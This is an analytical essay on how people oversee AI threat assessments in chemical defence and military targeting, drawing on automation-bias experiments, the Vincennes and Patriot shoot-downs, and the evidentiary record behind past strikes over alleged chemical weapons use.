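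ROE messages can already assign a task without authorizing armed force. In a fictional Department of Defense example for training staffs, ships must warn off intruders "using all means short of armed force". The third clause is similar, but it can't stop a crew from treating a high reading as evidence that an attack is imminent.

**Lost communications.** An air-defence unit that loses all contact with higher headquarters enters what the U.S. Army calls autonomous mode and makes its own decisions under the latest published ROE. "Autonomous" here describes the people, not the weapon. The sample rule works well in this case because the alarm, the masks and the duty officer are all on the base, and losing contact gives nobody new authority to fire.

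The rule works badly if the base's network fails and people in a distant hangar can't reach either named officer. If the cloud is an industrial chemical that their masks can't keep out, the second clause could trap them in it. The rule needs an exception that lets the senior person present lead a group out of immediate danger. It should also cover what to do when detectors stop reporting.

Suppose the software shows a high threat level, but a specialist with a hand-held kit finds nothing. Under the rule, everyone stays masked, the duty officer decides whether to evacuate, and the missile crew's authority does not change. This follows the air-defence practice of letting subordinates raise a warning but not lower it. However, one faulty detector could keep hundreds of people in masks for hours, in heat that may harm them more than the suspected gas. A time limit would help, such as giving the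 duty officer 30 minutes to end the alarm or explain in the log why it continues.

The draft also lets the software sound the alarm again a second after the officer ends it, if the faulty detector still reads high. The rule should require a new reading from a different detector before the software can overrule the officer.

Suppose the Americans at a shared base define a "high" threat as any probability above 5%, while their allies set the threshold at 20%. If an alarm indicated a probability of 9%, the Americans would put on masks while the allies beside them kept working without them. The two contingents could agree to use the lower threshold for masking, though this would mean more needless alarms. For evacuation, a single named officer needs to be responsible for the whole base, because otherwise one country's trucks could block the road that the other needs.

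The Department of Defense expects US commanders working alongside a multinational force to make reasonable efforts to agree on common ROE for the use of force. If they cannot agree, US forces keep their own rules and tell their partners before the operation starts. The sample rule makes that disagreement less dangerous, because neither country's threshold gives a crew permission to fire. If allies using American software had a rule that gave permission at "high", a programmer in the United States could change when another country's soldiers are allowed to shoot. Sending allies the readings and the probability as well as the colour would let each country apply its own threshold.

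### "Delegation is still a human decision"

People who would keep the existing rules reply that software can't delegate authority, so if authority has moved, a person moved it and can take it back.

The reply is mostly right about the captain's power to fire. The colonel signed the rule and could have refused, and the approval is on file. The colonel did give up control over when the power changed hands, but so does any commander who delegates in advance. The reply is even stronger for the general who takes over a decision, since that is an ordinary use of rank. Better screens may tempt generals to interfere more often, but the solution is restraint at headquarters, which no rule about AI would supply.

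It works less well for the engineer, who did choose the threshold but may have been outside the chain of command and may have thought of it as a technical setting. The colonel can't be said to have delegated a choice without knowing that someone was making it. Supporters of the existing rules could accept the sample rule's fifth clause without giving up their main argument, because that clause returns the choice to the commander.

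Recommendations that work as orders are the hardest case for defenders of the existing rules. Amoroso and colleagues argue that extra safeguards are needed even when a human takes the final decision, because time pressure, too much information and incentives from above often prevent that person from checking or disagreeing, which leaves only a façade of control. They propose slowing the process down at high-stakes decisions and training operators to be sceptical. Defenders can reasonably reply that both measures are possible without changing any ROE. New ROE might not help much anyway, since an officer who approves recommendations without reading them could fill in a new checklist just as quickly.

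## Whether people catch a wrong machine assessment

An officer's approval of a machine-assigned threat level adds little unless the officer sometimes notices when the level is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested this with chemical alarms. The closest evidence comes from experiments on aircraft recognition and simulated strikes, and from inquiries into crews who shot down the wrong aircraft.

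People can trust a machine's assessment too much or too little. Automation bias, the first error, can lead an officer to fire at a crop-spraying drone because of a false reading, or to leave people at a base unmasked because the system wrongly shows no threat. Psychologists call the opposite error algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to accept it. An officer who dismisses a true alarm may be making that error.

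### Experiments with aircraft and drones

In the largest experiment on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile, with some of its features hidden. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

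Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% for people least familiar with AI, peaked at 29% as familiarity grew, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often right. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

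*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

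The cadets therefore did better, but they were students, not serving officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet whose first answer was right and matched the AI's seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

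*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more worrying result. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried before deciding whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot, introduced with a warning that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed 58% of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, little better than chance.

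The most important difference between the two tasks for CBR warning is probably that the cadets could check the picture again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Those who gave in to the robot had also been less sure of their first answer. An officer who sees a threat level for an invisible gas, but no readings, is much closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. The tasks differ in other ways too, and the talking robot may have been unusually persuasive.

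A large study of serving personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite using a replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. One of the researchers writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and complains that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

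That complaint is fair, but being reluctant to trust software is different from being able to spot its mistakes. Someone who trusts it less in every case will reject good and bad recommendations alike. Evidence from actual operations is also disputed. Anonymous sources described Israeli reviewers approving AI-generated targets in Gaza within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such rushed reviews were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders made the important human decision when they chose that level, before any reviewer saw a target.

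Advice from a language model may be especially hard to doubt. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that these models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it. In three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that reviewers missed small but consequential errors when they read a long record of the agent's steps. Reviewers could similarly miss a wrong wind direction in a long CBR report written by a language model.

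### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier.

The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but several of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. One man also associated it with a code used by Iranian fighters, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield it had left. Fogarty attributed much of this to stress and to the crew's unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack they expected.

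Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate what happened when they say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. Aegis had the correct altitude, but it did not label the aircraft as an airliner. The large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Some of the crew probably never took in the correct information they are said to have rejected.

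The failure was almost the reverse in March 2003, when a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's software wrongly classified the returning jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.

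The inquiry also criticised decisions made long before that minute. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and the battery had deployed without its normal links to headquarters. The crew had trained on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

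Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures, made more likely by an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly found that training had taught operators to trust the software. It also counted nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the main fighting. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so trusting an automatic classification was less sensible than it might be during a heavy missile barrage.

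| | Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and software | Correct track of a climbing aircraft | Friendly jet classified as a missile |
| Display | No clear sign of climb or descent | A missile symbol, with little to contradict it |
| Training and preparation | Crew poorly prepared for conflicting reports under stress | Little practice with false alarms; no normal link to headquarters |
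| Human choice | Captain fired after hearing that the aircraft was descending | Crew fired without waiting for the track to change |

In a CBR system, either the operator or the software could make the mistake. A detector might correctly identify pesticide, but a frightened operator might announce nerve agent. Or the software might label the pesticide as nerve agent, and the crew might have no evidence to contradict it. A clearer display would help with the operator's mistake but could make the software's mistake more convincing.

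### What is known about the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, mostly children. It cites a New York Times report that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. According to the Times, the strike was a targeting mistake during an attack on an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building.

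US forces used AI in the wider campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped his staff sift through data. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources who said the tools flagged potential targets for commanders. None of this establishes that software selected the school or that a person failed to question its recommendation.

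In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Hegseth whether the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, had identified the school and whether anyone had verified it. Several weeks later he told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which doesn't answer the question, because software can recommend a target without making the decision. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian agency Mehr News, quotes an American senator as saying there was "no reason to believe" AI had been involved in targeting, though she wanted this confirmed. Her remark is hard to reconcile with reporting on the wider campaign, but she may be right about the school.

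No public finding appears to have settled whether people catch a wrong machine assessment. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) still listed questions that lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

An old record could have caused the mistake without any AI. If a database still listed the building as part of the base, an analyst might have chosen it by hand, and a reviewer who consulted the same database would have found nothing wrong. A similar problem could arise with a CBR display if the high threat level comes from a faulty detector and the officer checks it against a map that uses the same detector's readings.

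The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on 16 September 2026 on the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their testimony is a reason to measure how well reviewers perform, but it doesn't provide that measurement.

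Speed can also reduce the number of reviewers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. That may leave far fewer people able to point out that a building has become a school.

### How a chemical alarm differs

Evidence about targeting software may not apply to a chemical detector. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military system often don't transfer to another, and that people should specify which system they mean. Targeting staff may compare many possible targets over hours, while a CBR duty officer waits for an event that may never happen and has to respond almost immediately if it does.

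Lack of time probably makes automation bias worse. Drawing on earlier reviews, *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) performed better overall with AI but relied on it more under time pressure. A nerve agent attack leaves even less time to check the machine's assessment, and the officer may be answering several radios at once.

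Protective gear adds to the difficulty. A mask narrows the wearer's view and muffles speech, and a sealed suit traps heat, which makes it harder to concentrate. The cadets in the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes to complete it and presumably wore no masks. A crew that has spent three hours in full gear may therefore make more errors than they did, though nobody seems to have measured the difference for AI advice.

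Officers also get few chances to learn how accurate the system is. The cadets saw the correct answer after each of five practice pictures. At a real base, a detector might sound every day for six months without a single attack, or an officer might never find out what set it off. Holbrook's experiment is closer to these conditions because its participants received no feedback on whether they or the robot had been right.

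Training could provide the missing feedback, but US soldiers may now get less of it. Military Times reports that an update to Army Regulation 350-1 made the Army's CBRN training optional. Skipping it may be reasonable for a unit unlikely to face a chemical weapon, but that unit loses a safe opportunity to see a detector fail. The change doesn't show that skills have already declined.

Officers can't catch some errors because the software removes the evidence before they see it. A War on the Rocks article (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander sees the alternatives but gives too much weight to the machine's choice, from a process that removes alternatives before the commander knows they exist. CBR software might discard a faint reading as noise to reduce false alarms. If the reading came from the edge of a real cloud, even a sceptical officer would not know there was anything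 to question. The West Point experiment couldn't test this kind of error, because participants always made their own identification first.

### Ignoring a true alarm

Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect from automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of research on people and automation, says false alarms are a common reason people stop using an aid. American troops switched off their detectors for this reason in the Gulf War.

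Ignoring a detector's alarms can feel like good judgement. In the earlier invented example, about 91% of a single detector's alarms were false. An officer who ignored them all would be right about 91% of the time but would miss every attack the detector caught. Counting how often officers are right is therefore a bad way to assess them. A unit should count missed attacks and needless responses separately, and give much more weight to missed attacks when the response is only to put on a mask.

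The fear of blame may also push officers towards doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. An officer influenced by this bias might hesitate both to shoot and to sound the alarm.

An automatic siren sounds without waiting for the officer to decide, but soldiers may still hesitate, and they too may respond more slowly after repeated false alarms. If a more selective detector isn't available, commanders can limit an alarm to the part of the base at risk and tell soldiers afterwards what caused it, so that they don't conclude that nobody checks the alarms.

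### What might help

The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing. This suggests that trained people use information about reliability, but that information has to be accurate for the place where the system operates. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI can fail when conditions differ from those in its training data, and that a model trained on aerial images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia. Similarly, a false alarm rate measured in Utah may be a poor guide to the rate near a burning oil well.

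According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when they make the answer easier to check than to work out alone. In *Overseeing Agents*, a redesigned display made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. Both findings favour giving the officer a short list of evidence to check, as in the earlier sample display. A paragraph explaining why the software is confident would probably do more harm than good.

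A check on a machine's assessment needs to be independent of it, just as a second detector needs to be independent of the first. At the air base, that could mean a chemical test of a different type or a call to someone who can see the suspected drone, but people should put on their masks without waiting for the result. The Patriot crew had lost the link that might have given them another opinion, so a plan for confirmation also has to work when the network is down.

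**Deciding before seeing the advice.** *Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI if they have to make their own judgement first. A duty officer could look at the raw readings and write down "probably smoke" before looking at the AI's threat level. But people become attached to their first answer. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether the AI was right or wrong. This method is therefore better suited to deciding whether to strike a launch site, where sticking to a cautious first answer does less harm, than to deciding whether to put on masks.

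Exercises should let soldiers practise disagreeing with the software by sometimes including a wrong threat level, and sometimes a simulated attack that the software misses. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An exercise in which the software is always right could therefore teach soldiers to stop checking. Instructors also need to reveal the correct answer afterwards. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

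Appointing someone to argue against the software is a less certain remedy. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 48% changed their choice, with almost no difference between the robot and the human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the same adviser recommended protecting civilians. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their choice anyway. Even so, a sceptic who always speaks last may win the argument simply because of the order. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, which for a CBR cell would mean showing the case for an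 attack and the case for a false alarm side by side.

A headquarters can stop rewarding officers for fast approvals, but an incoming missile still limits how long they have to check the machine's assessment. For some chemical threats, the headquarters can gain time by ordering protection first. Once the crew at the air base have sealed their masks and suits, a drone trailing an unknown mist is less likely to kill them in the next minute, so they may have time to watch its flight path or call the orchard's owner before they fire. This doesn't help if the drone also carries explosives or if villagers downwind have no masks.

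## Whether detecting an agent can justify the use of force

A crew that has masked in time and confirmed that the mist is nerve agent still doesn't know enough to decide whether to use force. A single threat level can merge four findings that depend on different evidence:

- An agent is present. Detectors, test kits and laboratories can establish this.
- Someone released it deliberately. Shell fragments, a sprayer or an intercepted order would point that way.
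- A particular actor released it. The evidence might be a flight track, the design of a weapon or chemical traces that match a known stock.
- Another attack is imminent. This finding is about the future, so it needs signs such as a ground crew loading a second aircraft.

Confidence falls as these findings are combined. Suppose, with invented figures, that the commander is 95% sure an agent is present. If it is, there is an 80% chance that someone released it on purpose. If they did, there is a 70% chance that it was a certain militia, and if it was, a 30% chance that the militia is about to attack again. The chance that all four are true is

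0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.30 ≈ 0.16

The screen could correctly show a 95% chance of a chemical hazard when there was a 16% chance that the facts justified striking the militia in self-defence.

Different responses need different findings, assuming that nobody has declared the other side a hostile force:

| Response | Agent present? | Deliberate? | Which actor? | Another attack imminent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
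| Mask, warn or move | Suspicion is enough | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Treat or isolate the sick | Symptoms may be enough to start | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Shoot down a drone that is spraying | Reasonable belief | Needed | Only that this drone is the source | The attack is still under way |
| Strike a store or launcher in self-defence | Evidence of a weapon, perhaps unused | Evidence that someone means to use it | Needed | Needed |
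| Impose sanctions | Needed | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Punish a past attack by force | Needed | Needed | Needed | Often missing, so the legality is disputed |

Some of these findings were far more complete than others when governments acted on them. Four cases show what happened when outsiders checked the findings, and none of the four is known to have involved an AI threat level.

### Yellow rain

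In the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill and killed some. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, announced that material from Southeast Asia contained mycotoxins, poisons made by moulds. He and other officials accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using the toxins as weapons. His physical evidence at that point came largely from one leaf and stem collected in Cambodia.

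British and US government laboratories tested many more samples without finding the toxins, and the yellow spots turned out to be full of pollen. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley argued that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In 1984 they saw a shower of these droppings in Thailand. UN experts, who could not enter Laos or Cambodia, reached no firm conclusion. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. Bee droppings don't explain the deaths that refugees reported, so something else may have harmed some of them.

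Haig named a culprit before anyone had reliably shown that a weapon was present. Washington responded with accusations and diplomacy, so no one was bombed because of evidence that scientists disputed for years.

### The Al-Shifa plant

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, on President Bill Clinton's orders, US ships fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan.

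The CIA had reports that Osama bin Laden was helping to finance the plant. It also had a soil sample from nearby that tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. According to The New York Review of Books, the agency saw no other explanation, such as an accident, for so much EMPTA.

Others in the government were less sure. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 2001, recorded that Mary McCarthy, the White House's senior director for intelligence programs, initially warned that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility". She called the link to bin Laden rather uncertain. Senior State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation, but they and the White House counter-terrorism staff were probably relying on the same report. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the commission he had considered what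 would happen if they spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. All of Clinton's principal advisers agreed to the strike, although Attorney General Janet Reno had qualms. In an article that October, later excerpted in The Washington Times (2005), Berger wrote that holding back would have been "the height of irresponsibility".

Clinton and Berger still defended their judgement to the commission, which noted that no independent evidence had emerged to support it. According to Human Rights Watch, the US government had refused to let an independent laboratory analyse the soil and had rejected Sudan's request for a UN investigation.

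The plant's owner then commissioned his own tests. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance it breaks down into. When chemists added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, they could recover less than 2% of it after five days, so its absence weeks after the strike is weak evidence that it was never there. EMPA can probably last for years, so its absence is stronger evidence, although the owner paid for the tests and his samples may not have come from the spot the CIA sampled. The experiment also raises doubt about the American sample, which a laboratory supposedly analysed a month after collection. Unless storage slowed the breakdown, the soil must have held a great deal of EMPTA to begin with.

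Sudan may still have had a weapons programme somewhere. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that UN inspectors tracing Iraq's chemical weapons suspected a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum, but had no firm evidence. The owners' lawsuit didn't settle the matter, because a US appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Griffith (2010), ruled that it raised a political question judges could not decide.

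Even if the CIA's chemical analysis was right, it showed only that a nerve gas precursor was near the plant. Officials argued that destroying the plant would make bin Laden less likely to have nerve gas for a later attack. They had reason to worry about him, since he had just killed more than 200 people, but they apparently had no evidence that a chemical attack was imminent.

### Khan Shaykhun and Douma

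The evidence in Syria was much stronger. On 4 April 2017, sarin spread through the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The French Foreign Ministry's *National evaluation* put the death toll at more than 80. Less than three days later, US ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airbase on President Donald Trump's orders. The Japan Times (2017) reported that Washington said the sarin attack had come from that base.

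The U.S. government's detailed public case followed on 11 April (GBH, 2017). *The Assad Regime's Use of Chemical Weapons on April 4, 2017* (U.S. government, 2017) cited intercepted signals, imagery, videos and laboratory tests on several victims. It said that Syrian Su-22 jets from Shayrat had been near the town about 20 minutes before the first reports of an attack. Russia first called the evidence fabricated, then claimed that a Syrian air strike had hit a rebel chemical depot.

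The independent finding took nearly seven months. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017), a team set up by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), considered eight scenarios, including a bomb placed on the ground to frame the government. The shape of the crater and the light damage around it pointed to an aerial bomb. A laboratory study found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile. The investigators noted that this showed where the ingredient came from, not who had released the sarin.

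They were nevertheless confident that Syria was responsible, because several kinds of evidence supported this conclusion. They were less certain that the attack had come from the Shayrat airbase. A pilot from Shayrat said he had flown no closer than about 7 km to the town, and an expert calculated that a bomb could have reached the town from that distance. But the team found nothing specific to confirm whether a Su-22 from Shayrat had made the attack. An outside inquiry therefore supported Washington's conclusion about the Syrian government but did not settle whether the airbase Washington had struck was used in the attack.

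Syria rejected the finding, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs claimed in *Syria rejects report of OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017) that the investigators had followed American instructions. Russia had vetoed a renewal of the investigators' mandate two days before they delivered their report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Panel Cites Syrian Regime in Sarin Attack*.

A year later, on 7 April 2018, people in a building in Douma, near Damascus, died after a gas cylinder hit the roof. Six days later, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical programme. Trump announced the strikes in a televised address, reproduced in Lawfare's *Transcript*. The White House (2018) argued in *United States Assessment of the Assad Regime's Chemical Weapons Use*, issued the same day, that Syrian forces had used chlorine. It also thought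 they had used sarin, partly because of reports of convulsions and narrowed pupils.

OPCW inspectors reached the site about two weeks after the attack and had no mandate to name the attacker, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*. In March 2019 they reported that the toxic chemical contained reactive chlorine and that they found no evidence of nerve agents. The National reported that Russia accused rescue volunteers of staging the attack. The OPCW (2019) answered written questions from Russia and Syria, but two of its former inspectors publicly disputed the findings.

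An OPCW team authorised to identify attackers published its conclusions almost five years after the attack. The OPCW (2023) found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders, one of which killed 43 people the team could name. The investigators examined over 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples, but Syria never let them visit the site. They also investigated claims that the attack was staged and found no concrete information to support them.

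The White House was probably right about who attacked Douma, but its claim about sarin went beyond the evidence. A similar mistake at an air base could lead medics to give nerve-agent antidotes to people who had breathed chlorine, even if the commander had correctly identified the attacker.

Neither chemical attack in Syria hit American forces, so the strikes that followed did not rest on a unit's right of self-defence. US Justice Department lawyers concluded that the President could order the 2018 strikes on his own constitutional authority because they served important national interests and were limited in scale. Britain justified its participation on humanitarian grounds. Many international lawyers regarded both sets of strikes as unlawful reprisals. The White House argued that Syria would keep using chemical weapons until the consequences outweighed the military advantage. This argument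 for deterrence doesn't require evidence that another attack is imminent.

### Outbreaks and industrial chemicals

Sarin has few uses except killing people, so finding it is strong evidence of a weapon. Germs and industrial chemicals have innocent sources, so their presence is much weaker evidence of intent.

In 1984, salmonella made 751 people ill in The Dalles, Oregon. Health officials correctly identified the germ but did not realise it had been spread deliberately. They first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. About a year later, investigators found a matching strain in a laboratory belonging to a religious group, whose members had contaminated salad bars to influence a local election.

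A foreign army could correctly trace an agent to a weapons programme and still mistake an accidental release for an attack. Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. In the 1990s a team led by Meselson mapped where the victims had been and showed that most had been in a narrow band downwind of a military laboratory. The anthrax came from a weapons programme, but its release was an accident.

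Chlorine is an even harder case, because water-treatment works and factories across the world hold it legally. In January 2025, during Sudan's current civil war, the United States sanctioned the army chief, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, alleging that his forces had used chemical weapons. It published no evidence, and Sudan denied the allegation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. A later France 24 investigation of two suspected chlorine attacks in September 2024 gave the allegation its first public support, according to *Disturbing Reports of Sudan’s Military Using Chlorine Gas*.

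The National (2026) reported that several countries formally asked Sudan for clarification two years after those incidents. A former OPCW official told the newspaper that new material appeared to show people converting gas canisters into munitions. *Trove of documents reveals alleged chemical weapons stockpile in Sudan* (RUSI, 2026) quotes a more cautious judgement that images alone cannot definitively verify a stockpile of chlorine weapons, although the signs are strongly consistent with a weapons programme.

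Even a deliberate release may not be aimed at the people it reaches. The U.S. government suspected in 2017 that Syrian forces had mistakenly used chlorine on their own side the previous October. An American unit downwind of a fight between two local forces might likewise be exposed to an agent that neither side had aimed at it.

### What AI can add

Software such as CSC2 is already meant to estimate where a release began. To help with attribution, software could compare that estimate with radar tracks of aircraft, search a library of laboratory results for samples with the same impurities, or translate and sort thousands of files. The Khan Shaykhun investigators commissioned forensic analysis of more than 250 videos and photographs and had to translate over 435 files from Arabic. Software could probably shorten that work considerably, but it couldn't have got the OPCW access to Douma.

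Combining evidence properly also requires judging what each piece is worth. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if A did it ÷ chance of it if B did it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two armed groups are equally likely to have released an agent, and that a laboratory result is nine times as likely if group A did it. The result raises the odds that A is responsible from even to 9 to 1, or 90%. If two agencies pass on the same result and the software treats them as separate sources, it multiplies the odds by nine twice. The odds become 81 to 1, or almost 99%, even though the second report adds no new evidence.

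Officials made this kind of mistake before the Al-Shifa strike, when two offices read one report as two. The Joint Investigative Mechanism looked for circular reporting. It also found that witnesses disagreed about whether aircraft spotters had warned the town on the morning of the attack, and concluded that their accounts neither supported nor excluded any of the main scenarios. Such evidence has a multiplier of one and should make no difference, but a program that simply counted mentions of a chemical warning might raise its score.

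AI has also weakened an argument the US government made in both Syrian cases, in 2017 and 2018. The government argued that the opposition could not have fabricated so many videos without a large, highly organised campaign that someone would have noticed. Generating convincing video now takes far fewer people. Analysts would now need to put more weight on evidence that is harder to fake, such as satellite images from several companies or medical samples with an unbroken chain of custody.

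### Striking before an attack

Samuels is hopeful about stopping attacks early. An attacker needs protective equipment and special facilities, and has to handle, transport and position the agent. Intelligence services may see these steps, which he says creates "opportunities for interdiction" and could deter the attack. He doesn't specify what interdiction would involve. It could mean bombing a depot, but also stopping a lorry or publicly telling the enemy that it is being watched.

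There is some evidence that such signs exist. The U.S. government reported that people linked to Syria's chemical programme were at Shayrat in late March 2017, preparing for an attack, and were there again on 4 April. But it published this after the attack and didn't reveal when analysts had understood what they were seeing. US officials described similar preparations before the sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, which they said they had pieced together afterwards. Signs that look obvious after an attack may have been hard to pick out among ordinary traffic at an airbase.

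The best example of early action involved no force. In June 2017 the White House announced that it had seen possible preparations for another chemical attack and threatened Syria with severe consequences if it carried one out. No attack followed in the next few days, and the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said Syria seemed to have taken the warning seriously. Nobody outside the Syrian government can know whether Syria was planning an attack, but the warning killed no one, even if the intelligence was wrong.

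A strike has to meet a higher standard. US rules don't require an imminent threat to be immediate, so a commander could act before an aircraft loaded with sarin takes off. A depot that has held the same drums for ten years is much harder to call an imminent threat. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and many governments extend this to an imminent attack. Far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later, which was essentially the justification for striking Al-Shifa.

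Waiting until the crew loads the aircraft gives better evidence of intent, but it may leave only minutes to act, and the attack may succeed if the interceptors miss. These risks are the strongest argument for acting earlier, especially against a biological attack, which people might not notice once it has begun.

**False indicators.** Armies that expect an enemy to use gas also have protective suits and masks, and a pesticide plant has many of the same pipes and tanks as a weapons plant. Suppose software flags nine out of ten real weapons stores and only one in 20 innocent sites. If one in 200 of the sites it checks is a weapons store, more than nine out of ten flagged sites will be innocent. An enemy could also stage the signs at a medicine factory to provoke a strike, then invite journalists to see the ruins.

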